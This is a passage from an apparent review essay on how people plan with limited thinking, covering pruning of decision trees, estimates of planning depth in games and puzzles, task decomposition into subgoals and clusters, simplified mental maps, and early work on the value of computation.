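In the maze, each move always had the same result. When results are uncertain, people can also save effort by ignoring the unlikely ones. *Heuristic pruning of decision trees at low probabilities and probability discounting* (Sass, Gönner and colleagues, 2025) studied this in 57 adults aged 18 to 35 and 50 aged 65 to 75. Participants flew a spaceship among six planets for three moves, gaining or losing fuel at each planet. They could move to the next planet with certainty or try to jump to a more distant one. A jump reached its target 90% of the time in one condition and 50% in the other. When a jump missed, the ship was equally likely to land on either of the target's two neighbours.

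Each step has four possible outcomes, one for moving and three for jumping, so a complete plan covers 4³ = 64 branches. A player who assumes that jumps always succeed considers only 2³ = 8. In simulations, this shortcut did as well as full planning when jumps were reliable and earned 89% as much, relative to random play, when they weren't. Models with the shortcut also fitted people's choices better than models without it, in both age groups and both conditions.

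The shortcut saves a lot, but it can lead a player to badly misjudge an individual jump. Suppose the target is worth +20 and each neighbour −70, and the jump succeeds half the time. The player sees a gain of 20, but the jump's expected value is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × (−70) = −25. Participants also seemed to value jumps less because they were risky, especially the older adults, who treated a 90% chance of 100 points as worth about 36.

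Sass and colleagues leave open whether people choose this shortcut because it is efficient or ignore unlikely outcomes automatically. They suggest testing whether people give up the shortcut when it leads to worse results. The three groups in the maze provided this kind of test for losses.

### Pruning without missing the best plan

Computers also prune, but some of their methods guarantee the same result as a full search. The best known is alpha-beta pruning, for games with two opposing players. Suppose you can make move A or move B, and your opponent then has three replies. Each resulting position has a score that you want to be high and your opponent wants to be low.

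1. You examine the replies to A and find scores of 5, 3 and 8. Your opponent would choose 3, so A is worth 3.
2. You examine the first reply to B and find a score of 2. Your opponent can now hold you to 2 or less if you play B.
3. B can't beat A, so you choose A without examining the other two replies to B.

The skipped replies might score 100 or −100, but neither would change your choice. If one scored 100, your opponent wouldn't play it. The algorithm is named after the two numbers it tracks. Alpha is the score you can already guarantee (here 3), and beta is the most your opponent has to allow you (here 2 after B). The algorithm stops searching a branch when beta is no higher than alpha.

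The maze has no opponent, so nothing stops the player from collecting a large reward that lies behind a loss. To prune a branch safely, the player needs an upper limit on what it could still add. Suppose that in the three-press button game from the first section, the player has already found the plan worth 90 and knows that no press gives more than 140. Pressing left and then right gives −50, so one more press can bring the total to 90 at most, and the player can safely skip both endings. But opening with right gives −20 with two presses left, which could in principle lead to 260, so the player has to look further. This rule skips only two of the eight paths, while a player who stops at the loss of 70 skips four, including the best one.

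The human rule saves more computation because it depends only on how bad the loss is, not on whether the rest of the branch could make up for it. It therefore doesn't guarantee the best plan, or even a limit on how much the player gives up. Huys and colleagues point out that safe methods still take a lot of computation and need information that people rarely have.

Amir, Tyomkin and Hart (2022), in *Adaptive search space pruning in complex strategic problems*, compared people with alpha-beta search. They showed 915 people positions from larger versions of tic-tac-toe and asked them to find a move that would force a win, using a practice board to try out ideas. Alpha-beta search had to examine between 49 and 97,098 moves, depending on the position. People tried only 21 to 40 on average and almost no more for harder positions, yet their success rate fell only by a factor of two or three. They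 favoured promising squares and concentrated on lines that ran through their own last move. As a result, they often missed their opponent's winning moves, but in simulations with limited computation a narrow focus still did better than a wider one under most conditions.

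## How many steps ahead do people look?

Pruning makes a decision tree narrower. People can also make it shallower by looking only a few steps ahead, and in most laboratory tasks they seem to stop after two to six steps. The number varies with the task, the time available, the person's experience and how researchers measure it.

### Why depth is hard to measure

Researchers can't observe planning directly, so they infer its depth from people's choices. They build a model of the search, run it at different depths and look for the depth that best reproduces what the person did. The estimate can depend on the method. *Prospective Optimization with Limited Resources* (Snider, Lee and colleagues, 2015) estimated depth in two ways for the same six people playing the same game. One estimate was about 5 steps when the game ran slowly. The other, which used only moves that matched a single depth,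 was 3.3.

Studies also count different things. In a board game, depth usually includes the opponent's replies, so looking six moves ahead means three moves by each player. Some studies count subgoals, each of which may take several moves to reach, and others estimate how quickly people lose interest in the future instead of counting steps. The figures differ even within chess. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues, 2025) cites classic studies in which top players looked 3.6 to 5.4 moves ahead on average, and another in which grandmasters averaged 13.8.

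### A game between tic-tac-toe and chess

The most detailed estimate comes from van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023). They wanted a game that rewards deep planning but is easier to model than chess. In the one they used, two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ possible unfinished positions, far too many for anyone to search. Researchers have since tested language models on the game.

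The model of a human player scores positions with an evaluation function, which counts patterns that could grow into four in a row, weights each kind and adds up the results. It then uses best-first search to extend the line of play that currently looks best for both sides. In one illustration, Black has two possible moves, worth 2.3 and 1.8. The model extends the first and finds three replies for White, which lead to positions worth 0.3, 4.8 and 5.2 to Black. White would choose the reply worth 0.3, so the value of Black's first move drops to 0.3, and the model extends the second move next.

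The model also prunes moves with low values, adds random noise to its evaluations and leaves out some patterns at random, as a distracted player might. Van Opheusden and colleagues fitted the model's parameters, including the size of the tree, to each person's moves. Planning depth is the length of the best sequence of moves in the fitted model's tree.

Forty people played one another without a time limit, on a board with up to 36 empty squares. The model correctly predicted 41% of the moves that weren't used to fit it. In a separate experiment, people chose between two moves in positions picked to be difficult, and the model predicted their choice 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Thirty observers who knew the game correctly told the model's play from people's only 55% of the time.

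A model can predict choices well without working the way a person does, so the researchers also looked at thinking times and eye movements. People tended to take longer where the model searched for longer, but the correlation was only 0.35. The eye movements are better evidence, because the squares that ten people looked at had a correlation of 0.54 with the squares the model considered. That correlation depended partly on branches up to seven moves deep. Comparisons with 22 other models suggested that a good model needs pattern values, tree search and oversights. They didn't suggest that it needs pruning, so the study adds little evidence that people prune.

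The best-fitting depth was four to six moves, counting both players' moves. That is more than players reported looking ahead and more than some earlier studies found. Van Opheusden and colleagues warn against taking the estimate literally. Noise builds up along each line, so the model plans the first few moves firmly and the later ones loosely. The model also stops searching at random, often long after its choice has settled. When they made it stop once further search was unlikely to change the move, the estimated depth fell. Researchers can't infer people's stopping threshold from their choices alone, so changes in estimated depth are more trustworthy than the absolute estimate.

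### Practice and time pressure

People look further ahead with practice. Thirty people played computer opponents over five sessions, and their Elo ratings rose by about 90 points, enough to expect a score of about 63% against their former selves. Their estimated depth rose by about one move, even though they played faster in later sessions.

Van Opheusden and colleagues credit 36 of the points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights, and they subtract about 7 because the pattern weights got slightly worse. These figures don't add up to 90, and each is uncertain, but avoiding oversights seems to have mattered about as much as planning deeper. They also found a similar increase in depth among 1,000 users of a phone version who had each played at least 100 games. Those users' pattern weights also improved, perhaps because the weights started out worse.

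In another experiment, 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds for each move. If the model measures how much people search, they should search deeper when they have more time, and they did, by roughly half a move between the shortest and longest limits. But they didn't play any better. In the model, this is because they also overlooked more patterns when they had the most time. Judging by the learning experiment, the extra depth should have raised their rating by about 20 Elo points and the extra oversights should have lowered it by about 40, which is roughly consistent with the lack of improvement. It is unclear why people with more time would overlook more.

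### Search or pattern recognition?

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether chess experts win by looking further ahead. In a study published in 1946, Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud while choosing a move. He found no large differences between stronger and weaker players in how deeply they searched, how many moves they considered or which heuristics they used, according to *Chunks in expert memory*. The stronger players did better at rebuilding a position from memory after seeing it briefly. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon added scrambled positions to this memory test. Players did better with real positions, which suggested that they remember familiar groups of pieces, or chunks. On this view, a master mostly recognizes good moves and has less need to search for them.

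Later studies gave search a larger role. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe experiments in which players had to move quickly or count backwards while thinking, which was meant to disrupt search but leave recognition intact. Both constraints hurt experts more than novices. In *Adaptive expert decision making*, Campitelli and Gobet (2004) argued that earlier research had vastly underestimated how much experts can search. When they used complex positions, stronger players searched deeper and faster, and strong masters' figures were sometimes ten times those in earlier studies. They concluded that players search when a position requires it and rely on recognition when time is short. De Groot may have missed this difference in search between stronger and weaker players because his positions didn't require much search.

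In *Expertise in complex decision making*, Connors, Burns and Campitelli repeated de Groot's chess study with 22 players, including six grandmasters, and two positions. Grandmasters and international masters searched faster than weaker players, but the researchers thought the results supported de Groot's overall conclusions.

The evidence from four-in-a-row favours search, at least in that game. Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, accepted that its players searched deeper as they improved, but called the game relatively simple. This matters because chess has many patterns that people learn only through long experience or teaching, while newcomers to four-in-a-row in the laboratory already knew roughly which patterns were valuable. Van Opheusden and colleagues themselves expect pattern knowledge to matter more in chess.

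The two explanations may be compatible. In a memory test with four-in-a-row positions, better players were especially good at rebuilding the patterns that the model uses. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that recognizing these patterns quickly lets players evaluate more positions in the same time and so search deeper. But if people use patterns that the model doesn't include, researchers who rely on it could mistake one explanation for the other. Several alternative versions of the model gave the same result, but the researchers acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

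### Giving up depth before precision

When time is short, people might look fewer steps ahead, or they might look just as far but evaluate each option more crudely. Snider and colleagues tested which they do using a triangular grid of disks that scrolled down a touchscreen. Players started at the bottom and moved up by touching one of the two disks above their last one, and larger disks earned more points. The grid moved three times as fast in one condition as in the other. Only six people took part, including two of the study's authors.

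The researchers compared people's scores with those of simulated players that examined every path a fixed number of rows ahead and made a new plan after a fixed number of steps. At the slow speed, people scored about as well as a simulated player that looked four rows ahead and replanned at every step, or five rows ahead and replanned less often. At the fast speed, they scored about as well as one that looked two rows ahead and replanned at every step, or three rows ahead and replanned only when its plan ran out.

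Snider and colleagues took this as a sign that people have a fixed amount of computation available. Checking every path takes about (d + 1) · 2ᵈ / r operations per step, where d is the number of rows looked ahead and r is the number of steps between plans. Looking two rows ahead and replanning at every step takes 3 × 4 = 12 operations, while looking three rows ahead and replanning every third step takes 4 × 8 / 3, or about 11. These totals are close, but they are weak evidence that people traded frequent replanning for looking further ahead. Any simulated player that replans less often must look further ahead to earn the same score, so this pattern would appear whatever people were doing.

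The evidence on how precisely people compared disk sizes is stronger. The researchers simulated players who chased only the largest disks and others who only avoided the smallest. Neither shortcut explained people's paths as well as using the actual sizes did. At the fast speed, people looked less far ahead but still took small differences in size into account.

People in the disk task also showed no sign of pruning, unlike the volunteers in the six-box maze. Snider and colleagues suggest that people could see the disks' values at a glance, while the maze players had to remember theirs. The disks also took points away only if a player missed them, so there was no large loss along the path to make anyone stop looking further ahead.

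### Fitting the depth to the problem

If looking ahead takes effort, a sensible planner would look only as far as each problem requires. Eluchans and colleagues tested whether people do this, using 90 puzzles on a phone. Players had 60 seconds to trace a path through a grid that collected every gem without visiting any point twice. They could backtrack to undo part of a path. The researchers recruited 160 people and analysed the 65 who tried at least 80 puzzles.

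Steps here are counted in gems collected rather than moves. A simulated planner of depth 3 finds the shortest path that collects three gems, follows it and then plans again. A planner of depth 1 always goes to the nearest gem, which solves some puzzles but leads to a dead end in others. The researchers sorted the puzzles by the smallest depth that could solve them, from one to eight, and compared each planner's behavior with what people did before they first backtracked.

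In all eight groups, the planner that was most often the best match for people looked only as many steps ahead as required. A planner that adjusted its depth this way also described people better than any planner that looked a fixed number of steps ahead. Half the puzzles offered double points, but the pattern was the same in both halves.

This is good evidence that people look far enough ahead, but weaker evidence that they look no further than they need to. A planner that is too shallow gets stuck, so it poorly matches anyone who solves the puzzle at the first attempt. The harder test is to compare people with planners that look further than necessary. Eluchans and colleagues found that the planners fitted people much better when they made some random moves, but a planner that adjusted its depth could then no longer be distinguished from one that always used a depth of eight.

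The study also leaves open how people would know the right depth before solving the puzzle. They might judge it from the general look of the grid, or they might start with a shallow search and deepen it until something works. Eluchans and colleagues also found that people preferred points with many well-connected neighbours, even when these weren't on the shortest path. This preference may have kept them out of dead ends.

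### Searching a maze

In the gem puzzles, people could see everything from the start. Kryven, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Approximate planning in spatial search*, hid part of the problem. Players searched mazes for an exit that was equally likely to be behind any black tile, and tried to reach it in as few steps as possible. The tiles formed rooms, and all the tiles in a room became visible together. The researchers modelled a limited horizon by discounting later costs:

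C = s + p · e + γ · (1 − p) · C′

C is the expected cost of going to a room next, and s is the number of steps needed to see into it. The exit is in that room with probability p, and reaching it then takes e more steps on average. Otherwise the search continues, and C′ is the cost of the best next room. When γ = 1, the player maximizes expected utility. When γ is smaller, the player gives less weight to what happens if the exit isn't in the first room.

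Suppose a maze's exit is equally likely to be in either of two rooms. Each room is 5 steps from the start, and the rooms are 10 steps apart. Once a player sees into the room with the exit, the exit is on average 1 step away if it is the compact room and 3 steps away if it is the long one. Starting with the compact room takes an average of 5 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (10 + 3) = 12 steps, and starting with the long room takes 5 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (10 + 1) = 12, so the order makes no difference. If the player multiplies the last term, for going on to the second room, by γ = 0.8, the totals become 10.7 and 10.9, and the player should start with the compact room.

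People showed this preference in an actual maze of this kind, which appeared in two orientations. Of the 116 participants, 71% went to the compact room first in one orientation and 68% did in the other. People who discounted less also tended to think longer before their first move and decide faster afterwards, as we would expect if they planned more at the start.

A discount rate doesn't directly measure how far ahead people look, though. As in the models of the six-box maze, stopping early looks the same as caring less about what comes later. In a second experiment, with 100 people and larger mazes, the planner whose predictions correlated best with people's choices misjudged probabilities but had no discounting. Kryven and colleagues think the evidence for a limited horizon is strong, but they don't say which of their models is best overall.

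### Using habits beyond the horizon

A planner that stops early still needs an estimate of what lies beyond, and past experience can supply one. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, call this plan-until-habit. The agent simulates d steps and then inserts a value stored from past experience. For d = 3, the value of action a in state s is:

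Q(s, a) = r₀ + γ · r₁ + γ² · r₂ + γ³ · Q_habit(s′, a′)

The first three terms are the rewards the agent foresees. Q_habit is the stored value of a′, the best action in s′, the state the agent has reached by then. The agent acts purely from habit (model-free choice) when d = 0, and plans everything (model-based choice) when d is large enough to reach the end.

In the three-press button game, an experienced player might have learned that the position after left is worth 160 and the position after right is worth 40. Looking one step ahead is then enough to find the best plan, since −70 + 160 = 90 and −20 + 40 = 20. But if the player hears that the press worth 140 now earns nothing, the stored value of 160 is out of date. A player who looks only one step ahead still opens with left and can finish on −50 at best, while opening with right could have earned 20. A player who looked two steps ahead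 would have taken the change into account.

To see whether people plan this way, Keramati and colleagues added a stage to the two-step task. A first choice led to one of two screens, and a second choice led to one of four final screens, only one of which held a point. Each choice had its usual result 70% of the time and a rare one otherwise. The point stayed in place for about five rounds and then moved. After someone wins a point, the three strategies recommend different first choices in the next round:

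| Results of the two choices | Full planning | One step, then habit | Habit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual, usual | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
| Usual, rare | Switch | Repeat | Repeat |
| Rare, usual | Switch | Switch | Repeat |
| Rare, rare | Repeat | Switch | Repeat |

A full planner aims for the final screen that held the point. Someone who plans one step ahead aims for the middle screen that came before it, and someone acting from habit repeats their last action.

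Fifteen people had two seconds for each choice, and another 15 had 0.7 seconds. Both groups' choices looked like a mixture of full planning and planning one step and then following habit. The best models of the first choice included no pure habit. The group with less time relied less on full planning and more on planning one step. It was also more habitual at the second choice, where only one step remained. The result fits the other evidence that time pressure makes planning shallower.

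It also shows why stored values matter. In the simplest models of the six-box maze, a player who stops looking ahead counts everything after that point as zero. Here, that player would have no reason to prefer either first choice, because neither earns anything immediately. But people did have preferences.

However, the groups were small, and the group with less time also played more rounds, 500 instead of 350. People tend to rely more on habit with practice, so the extra rounds may have contributed to the difference. The theory also needs a rule for when to stop simulating and which branches to follow. Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati (2019), in *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values*, proposed a rule that weighs the accuracy gained from a deeper search against the time it takes.

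## How do people break long plans into parts?

People can also shorten a search by splitting the plan into parts. A plan with twelve choices between two actions has 2¹² = 4,096 possible sequences. If the plan has three independent parts with four choices each, a planner can find the best version of each part separately and check only 3 × 2⁴ = 48 sequences.

The parts of a plan are rarely independent, because where one part ends determines where the next begins. Suppose the first part of a journey earns 10 points if it ends in town A and 8 if it ends in town B, and the second part earns 2 points starting from A and 9 starting from B. Someone who plans each part separately goes to A and gets 12 points in total, when going to B would have earned 17.

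A planner can avoid this mistake by working out each later part from every place where it might begin. In the twelve-choice plan, if the first two parts can each end in only two places, the planner checks 16 + 32 + 32 = 80 sequences, far fewer than 4,096. But if every sequence ends somewhere different, the planner checks 16 + 256 + 4,096 = 4,368, and splitting the plan saves nothing. A plan is therefore best split where only a few links connect one part to the next.

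### Three meanings of "chunk"

Psychologists use "chunk" for several different things. The familiar groups of pieces that chess players remember, such as a castled king behind its pawns, are perceptual chunks. Chase and Simon identified them by timing players as they rebuilt positions from memory. Players tended to place a few related pieces in quick succession, pause for more than two seconds, then place another group. These chunks help a player remember and judge a position, but they aren't plans.

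An action chunk is a sequence of actions that someone stores and carries out as a unit, such as the keystrokes of a familiar password. A subgoal is a state that someone plans to reach before planning further, such as having the largest disk free to move in the Tower of Hanoi. It doesn't specify which actions to take to get there.

In reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from rewards, researchers describe extended actions as options. Solway, Diuk and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*, define an option by three components:

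- an initiation set, which contains the states where the option may start
- a policy, which gives an action for each state along the way
- a termination function, which gives the probability that the option ends in each state

For example, the option "go to the door" can start anywhere in a room. Its policy is to take a step toward the door from wherever the agent is, and the option ends with probability 1 when the agent reaches the door. The agent picks an option as if it were a single action and then follows its policy until the option ends. If something knocks the agent off course, this policy still leads to the door, while a fixed sequence of steps might take the agent into a wall.

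Options can also help a planner with a poor memory. *Model-based hierarchical reinforcement learning and human action control* describes simulated planners that tended to lose their place when they imagined long sequences. When memory was so limited that step-by-step planners failed, those that imagined jumping from one subgoal to the next could still reach the goal. Jumping ahead also lets people plan when they can't predict the details. A chess player may have a good idea of their chance of beating an opponent without being able to foresee the moves.

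### Sequences that run to the end

Carrying out a stored sequence is fast because the person doesn't have to choose at every step, but it can go wrong if something unexpected happens partway through. In 2012 Amir Dezfouli and Bernard Balleine proposed that habits are often stored sequences. They tested this in 2013 with a version of the two-step task, in which a first choice usually leads to one screen but occasionally to another.

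Suppose someone wins by pressing left and then right. If they have stored "left, right" as a unit, they may start the same sequence in the next round. They will then tend to press right even if the first press takes them to the other screen, where the right-hand symbol is different. Dezfouli and Balleine found this pattern. People were more likely to repeat a rewarded second press if they had also repeated the first, and they made the second press faster, which suggests they had already chosen it. A general tendency to repeat successful presses would not depend on the first press.

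The result also complicates the usual interpretation of the two-step task. Someone who repeats a rewarded first choice after an unusual transition may be deliberately choosing a whole sequence that worked last time rather than relying on stored values.

### Splitting up the maze

*Interplay of approximate planning strategies* (Huys, Lally and colleagues, 2015) provides the best evidence that people split up a search without being told to. In this later study with the six-box maze, people planned three to five moves. Three of the maze's moves lost 70 points each, and one gained 140. The researchers gave no advice on how to plan and again inferred people's shortcuts by fitting models to their choices.

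In *How to divide and conquer the world, one step at a time*, Daniel, Schuck and Niv describe one of the five-move problems. The best route collected the large reward twice, but people most often chose a route that collected it once.

| Route | Points for each move | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Best | −70, +140, −70, −70, +140 | 70 |
| Most common | −20, −20, +140, −20, −20 | 60 |

Splitting the problem at the large reward would explain this choice. A player who plans only as far as the first gain of 140 compares −70 + 140 = 70 with −20 − 20 + 140 = 100 and takes the second route. The two remaining moves lose another 40 points. The player gives up 10 points, but searching three moves and then two means considering 8 + 4 = 12 sequences instead of the 32 for all five moves.

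Pruning would also explain why people often didn't take the best route, because that route opens with a large loss. An automatic attraction to the reward doesn't explain the most common route, since the best route reaches the first reward one move sooner. One problem can't distinguish pruning from the use of subplans, but Huys and colleagues modeled many problems and found evidence for both. People mostly ended their subplans with the move that gained 140, and these splits reduced the computation needed by nearly as much as possible. Within each subplan, people still stopped considering branches at large losses, even when this lost them points.

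People also reused their own earlier solutions instead of working them out again, a strategy computer scientists call memoization. Different people came to favour different sequences, depending on what they had tried early in the experiment. When no useful sequence was available from the current box, they tended to move one box along and plan from there.

Daniel and colleagues point out that the 140-point reward was an obvious place to end a subplan, and that people might do worse without such a cue. The result therefore doesn't show that people are generally good at splitting up problems. The estimate of how much computation people saved also leaves out the computation needed to find the best way to split a problem, which can be enormous.

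### Subtasks that are easy to reuse

People need some other way to decide where to split a task when nothing as obvious as a large reward marks the end of a part. Splitting it in the wrong places can be worse than not splitting it. Solway and colleagues simulated an agent learning to cross a set of connected rooms. It found the shortest route much sooner when it started with routines for reaching the doorways, but routines for reaching the corners made it learn much more slowly than an agent with no routines.

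They argued that the best set of subtasks is the one that makes it easiest to discover good behaviour across all the tasks an agent will face. To measure this, imagine an agent that fills in its policies at random. The best hierarchy gives this agent the highest probability of getting every task right:

P = 1/k₁ × 1/k₂ × 1/k₃ × …

Each k is the number of options at a choice the agent has to get right. Subtasks raise this probability because the agent has to get a shared sequence of actions right only once. But they also lower it, because each subtask adds another option.

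Suppose ten tasks all pass through the same three junctions, with three exits at each. Without subtasks, an agent choosing at random has to make 30 correct choices, and its chance is 1 in 3³⁰, or about 1 in 206 trillion. With one subtask covering all three junctions, it has to make three correct choices within the subtask, then pick the subtask from four options in each of the ten tasks. Its chance is 1 in (3³ × 4¹⁰), or about 1 in 28 million. Solway and colleagues proved that the hierarchy that gives the agent the best chance also gives the shortest possible description of the behaviour.

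In networks with tightly connected regions and few links between them, the best subtasks usually lead to those links, or bottlenecks. Solway and colleagues used an imaginary town of ten locations to test whether people find bottlenecks. Forty people learned which locations were next to each other but never saw a map. Every location had three neighbours, so the number of neighbours didn't reveal the bottlenecks. People then chose where to put a bus stop that they could ride to from anywhere while making deliveries. After adjusting for chance, they picked the two bottleneck locations first 4.4 times as often as the others.

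The question about the bus stop may have prompted people to look for a central location, so two further experiments left it out. In one, ten people listed the locations on a shortest route in any order they liked, and they tended to name the bottleneck first. In the other, 21 people judged whether a location lay on the shortest route between two others, and they answered faster when it was at the bottleneck. Both suggest that people think of the bottleneck before they fill in the other steps.

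A fourth experiment used the Tower of Hanoi, where the best hierarchy has three regions, one for each position of the largest disk. Some problems have two equally short solutions, one that moves the largest disk once and one that moves it twice. Of 35 people, 17 usually chose the solution with one move of that disk, which crosses between regions once, and seven usually chose the other. The pieces in this version were all the same size, so people weren't simply avoiding a bulky disk.

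*Gaze dynamics prior to navigation support hierarchical planning* cites related brain imaging evidence suggesting that people planning trips on a virtual subway organize them by lines and stations. These studies provide good evidence that people plan in parts, but less evidence about why they choose particular parts, because several theories predict that people will notice bottlenecks.

### Clusters of places

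Tomov, Yagati and colleagues (2020), in *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning*, proposed that people group nearby states into clusters, plan a route between the clusters, and work out the steps inside each cluster only when they reach it. For example, someone travelling from Massachusetts to an ice cream shop in Spain thinks about the flight before the walk to the taxi.

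Planning over nested clusters of locations can save a lot of computation. With a billion locations and nine levels of clusters, a planner needs on the order of 19 units of time and memory to find its first steps, compared with a billion for an ordinary breadth-first search. The saving applies to these first steps, since the traveller still has to work out and take the rest along the way.

In the theory, people assume that the states of the world form hidden clusters, and they infer these clusters from three kinds of evidence. States probably belong together if they have many links to one another, if trips often start at one and end at the other, or if they offer similar rewards. The planner remembers only one link, called a bridge, between each pair of clusters, so it may miss a shortcut that crosses elsewhere.

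Tomov and colleagues tested the theory in eight experiments. They found that the trips people had made could shape their clusters even when the network's layout didn't favor any grouping. These clusters could help or hinder people, depending on the new trip. Both results also appeared when people could see the whole network, so participants weren't just mistaken about the layout. Rewards also affected the clusters, although similar rewards alone don't make a group of places easier to plan through. This suggests that people's clusters partly reflect guesses about what goes together, and not only what would save computation.

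### Subgoals that save search

Correa, Ho and colleagues, in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, included the cost of planning directly. Consider someone who has to get from work to the post office and rarely makes that trip. It may be easier to head for a familiar café and plan the rest from there, even if the route is slightly longer. In simplified notation, the value of the best sequence of subgoals from state s is:

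V(s) = max_z [ −steps(s, z) − search(s, z) + V(z) ]

Here z is the next subgoal or the final goal, steps(s, z) is the length of the path to it, and search(s, z) is the time a search algorithm takes to find that path. V is zero at the final goal. The best set of subgoals gives the highest average V over all the trips a person might make. This set depends on the algorithm, so the same network can have different best subgoals for different planners.

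Subgoals can make other mental work easier too. *A space of goals* gives the example of "aiming off", a technique mountaineers use in poor visibility. A walker looking for a bridge in fog might head for a point on the stream well to the left of the bridge, then turn right and follow the bank. The route is longer, but the walker doesn't need to know exactly where they are.

### A network on which the theories disagree

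In one example, six locations, A to F, are arranged in a ring. A courier makes four trips equally often: A to C, C to A, D to F and F to D. The theories split this problem up differently.

| Theory | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Solway and colleagues | No subtasks |
| Tomov and colleagues | Two clusters, ABC and DEF |
| Correa and colleagues | Subgoals at B and E |

Solway and colleagues argue that subtasks help because they can be reused. In a task with four trips, each requiring two correct choices between two directions, an agent that chooses at random without subtasks has a 1 in 256 chance of getting every trip right. No two trips cover the same stretch in the same direction, so no subtask can be reused, and adding subtasks only gives the agent more options at the start of each trip.

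In Tomov and colleagues' theory, people use trips as evidence about the clusters. Suppose they assume that any given destination in another cluster is half as likely as one in the same cluster. Each trip then doubles the odds that the clusters are ABC and DEF rather than, say, BCD and EFA, because the courier never crosses between ABC and DEF. After four trips, the odds have risen sixteenfold. But the clusters can make a new trip longer than necessary. If the planner remembers C–D as the bridge, it goes from A to F through B, C, D and E, although F is right next to A.

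In Correa and colleagues' theory, the best subgoals depend on how the courier searches. Suppose the courier checks the nearest locations first, in random order when they are equally near. Finding C from A takes 3.5 checks on average. With B as a subgoal, it takes 3, with 1.5 to find B and 1.5 to find C from there. B is useful because it reduces the number of checks without making the two-step trip longer. If the courier can have only two subgoals, B and E are the best pair, because E saves the same amount on trips between D and F.

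The three theories would be harder to tell apart if the ring had an obvious bottleneck. Correa and colleagues compared them more broadly by analysing 11,117 networks and then running an experiment with 806 people on 30 of those networks. They drew the 30 at random from the 1,676 that suited the experiment, which kept them from choosing examples that favoured their own theory. The researchers' theory fitted people's responses better than the two rival accounts of optimal subgoals did.

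However, the best fit came from an even simpler rule, which favours locations with high betweenness centrality, those that lie on a large share of the shortest routes between other locations. Correa and colleagues see this as support for their theory, because the rule finds subgoals that reduce search and takes little computation to apply. That is plausible, but people might also choose these locations simply because they pass through them often. The experiment supports the theory as an account of which subgoals people choose, but it gives weaker evidence that they choose them *because* they reduce the computation needed for planning.

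People can also learn to split problems better. In *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning*, Consul, Heindrich and colleagues (2021) used a computer to search for strategies that first choose a final destination by its own value and only then plan how to get there. Teaching people these strategies improved their performance on problems that required planning up to eight steps ahead, which suggests that they had not already been splitting those problems in the best way.

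### Planning with a simplified map

The planners described so far know the whole problem and choose how to divide it. In their 2026 review, Kuperwajs and colleagues point out that most earlier studies of planning assumed that people have a complete, fixed representation of the problem. People might instead leave parts of it out.

In 2022 Mark Ho and colleagues proposed a theory of which parts people include. It gives each simplified map m a value:

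Value(m) = U(πₘ) − C(m)

πₘ is the plan that would be best if the simplified map were accurate. U(πₘ) is how well that plan works in the real environment, and C(m) is the mental cost of the map, which rises with the number of objects in it.

Suppose a wall stands between a walker and their destination, and there is a pond off to one side. A walker who takes the wall into account needs 10 steps, while one who forgets it has to turn back and needs 14. The pond makes no difference to the route. If each step and each remembered object costs one point, the possible maps have these values:

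| Objects on the map | Steps | Value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | −14 |
| Pond | 14 | −15 |
| Wall | 10 | −11 |
| Wall and pond | 10 | −12 |

The best map includes the wall and leaves out the pond. An empty map takes less effort to hold in mind, but planning with it adds enough steps to outweigh that saving.

Ho and colleagues tested the theory by asking people to move through a grid with obstacles. Afterwards, people rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. In a memory test, they also saw two possible positions for an obstacle and were asked which was correct. They reported being more aware of the obstacles the theory predicted they would include when planning, and remembered those obstacles better. Because people might just remember whatever they passed, the researchers also used grids in which some of the important obstacles were far from the best route. The theory still helped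 to predict what people remembered.

The tests show that people pay more attention to what matters for the plan, but not how they know what matters before they have planned. Calculating the best simplified map directly would mean planning with every possible map and comparing the results, which takes more work than planning once with the full map. People must therefore find a useful map with less work, perhaps by starting with a few objects and adding others when they block a plan.

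Kuperwajs and colleagues also describe the successor representation, which simplifies a problem by storing how often an agent can expect to visit each state. The agent can then estimate an action's value by combining these expected visits with the rewards, without simulating each step. They place the successor representation at one end of a scale and step-by-step simulation at the other. Planning by subgoals falls in between, because each imagined step covers several real ones.

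## What would an optimal use of limited thinking look like?

Some of the theories of subgoals and simplified maps subtract a cost of thinking from the value of the plan that the thinking produces. Researchers can do the same for planning as a whole by assigning a cost to every step of thinking, then working out which steps are worth taking and when to stop. Shortcuts such as pruning and satisficing can then follow from the costs instead of being assumed one by one. Simon raised this possibility in 1955 but didn't pursue it, whereas computer scientists did because their programs kept running out of time.

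### From the best action to the best program

In 1968 the mathematician I. J. Good proposed that a chess program could choose which calculations to do based on how much each was likely to improve its move. He later defined "type II rationality" as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs."

Horvitz (1987), in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, applied the idea to an intensive-care system that estimates how likely a patient is to have a certain condition. The estimate gets more precise the longer the system computes, but the patient is struggling to breathe, and delay can be harmful. The net value of the answer rises at first and then falls, and the system should stop at the peak. If the patient suddenly gets worse, the peak comes sooner, and a cruder method may become the better choice. Suppose a careful method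 gives an answer worth 90 points after ten minutes and a crude one gives an answer worth 60 after one minute. If each minute of delay subtracts 2 points, the careful method is better, by 70 to 58. If each minute subtracts 5 points, the crude method is better, by 55 to 40.

*Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) defined the expected value of computation, and Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a general theory around the same idea in 1991. The value of computation is the expected gain in decision quality from taking a step of thinking and then continuing in the best way, minus the cost of the thinking. An agent should keep thinking as long as some step has positive value, then act.

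However, working out the value of each step also takes thought. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, argued that this matters for what we should call optimal, and they compared several standards by what each one optimizes:

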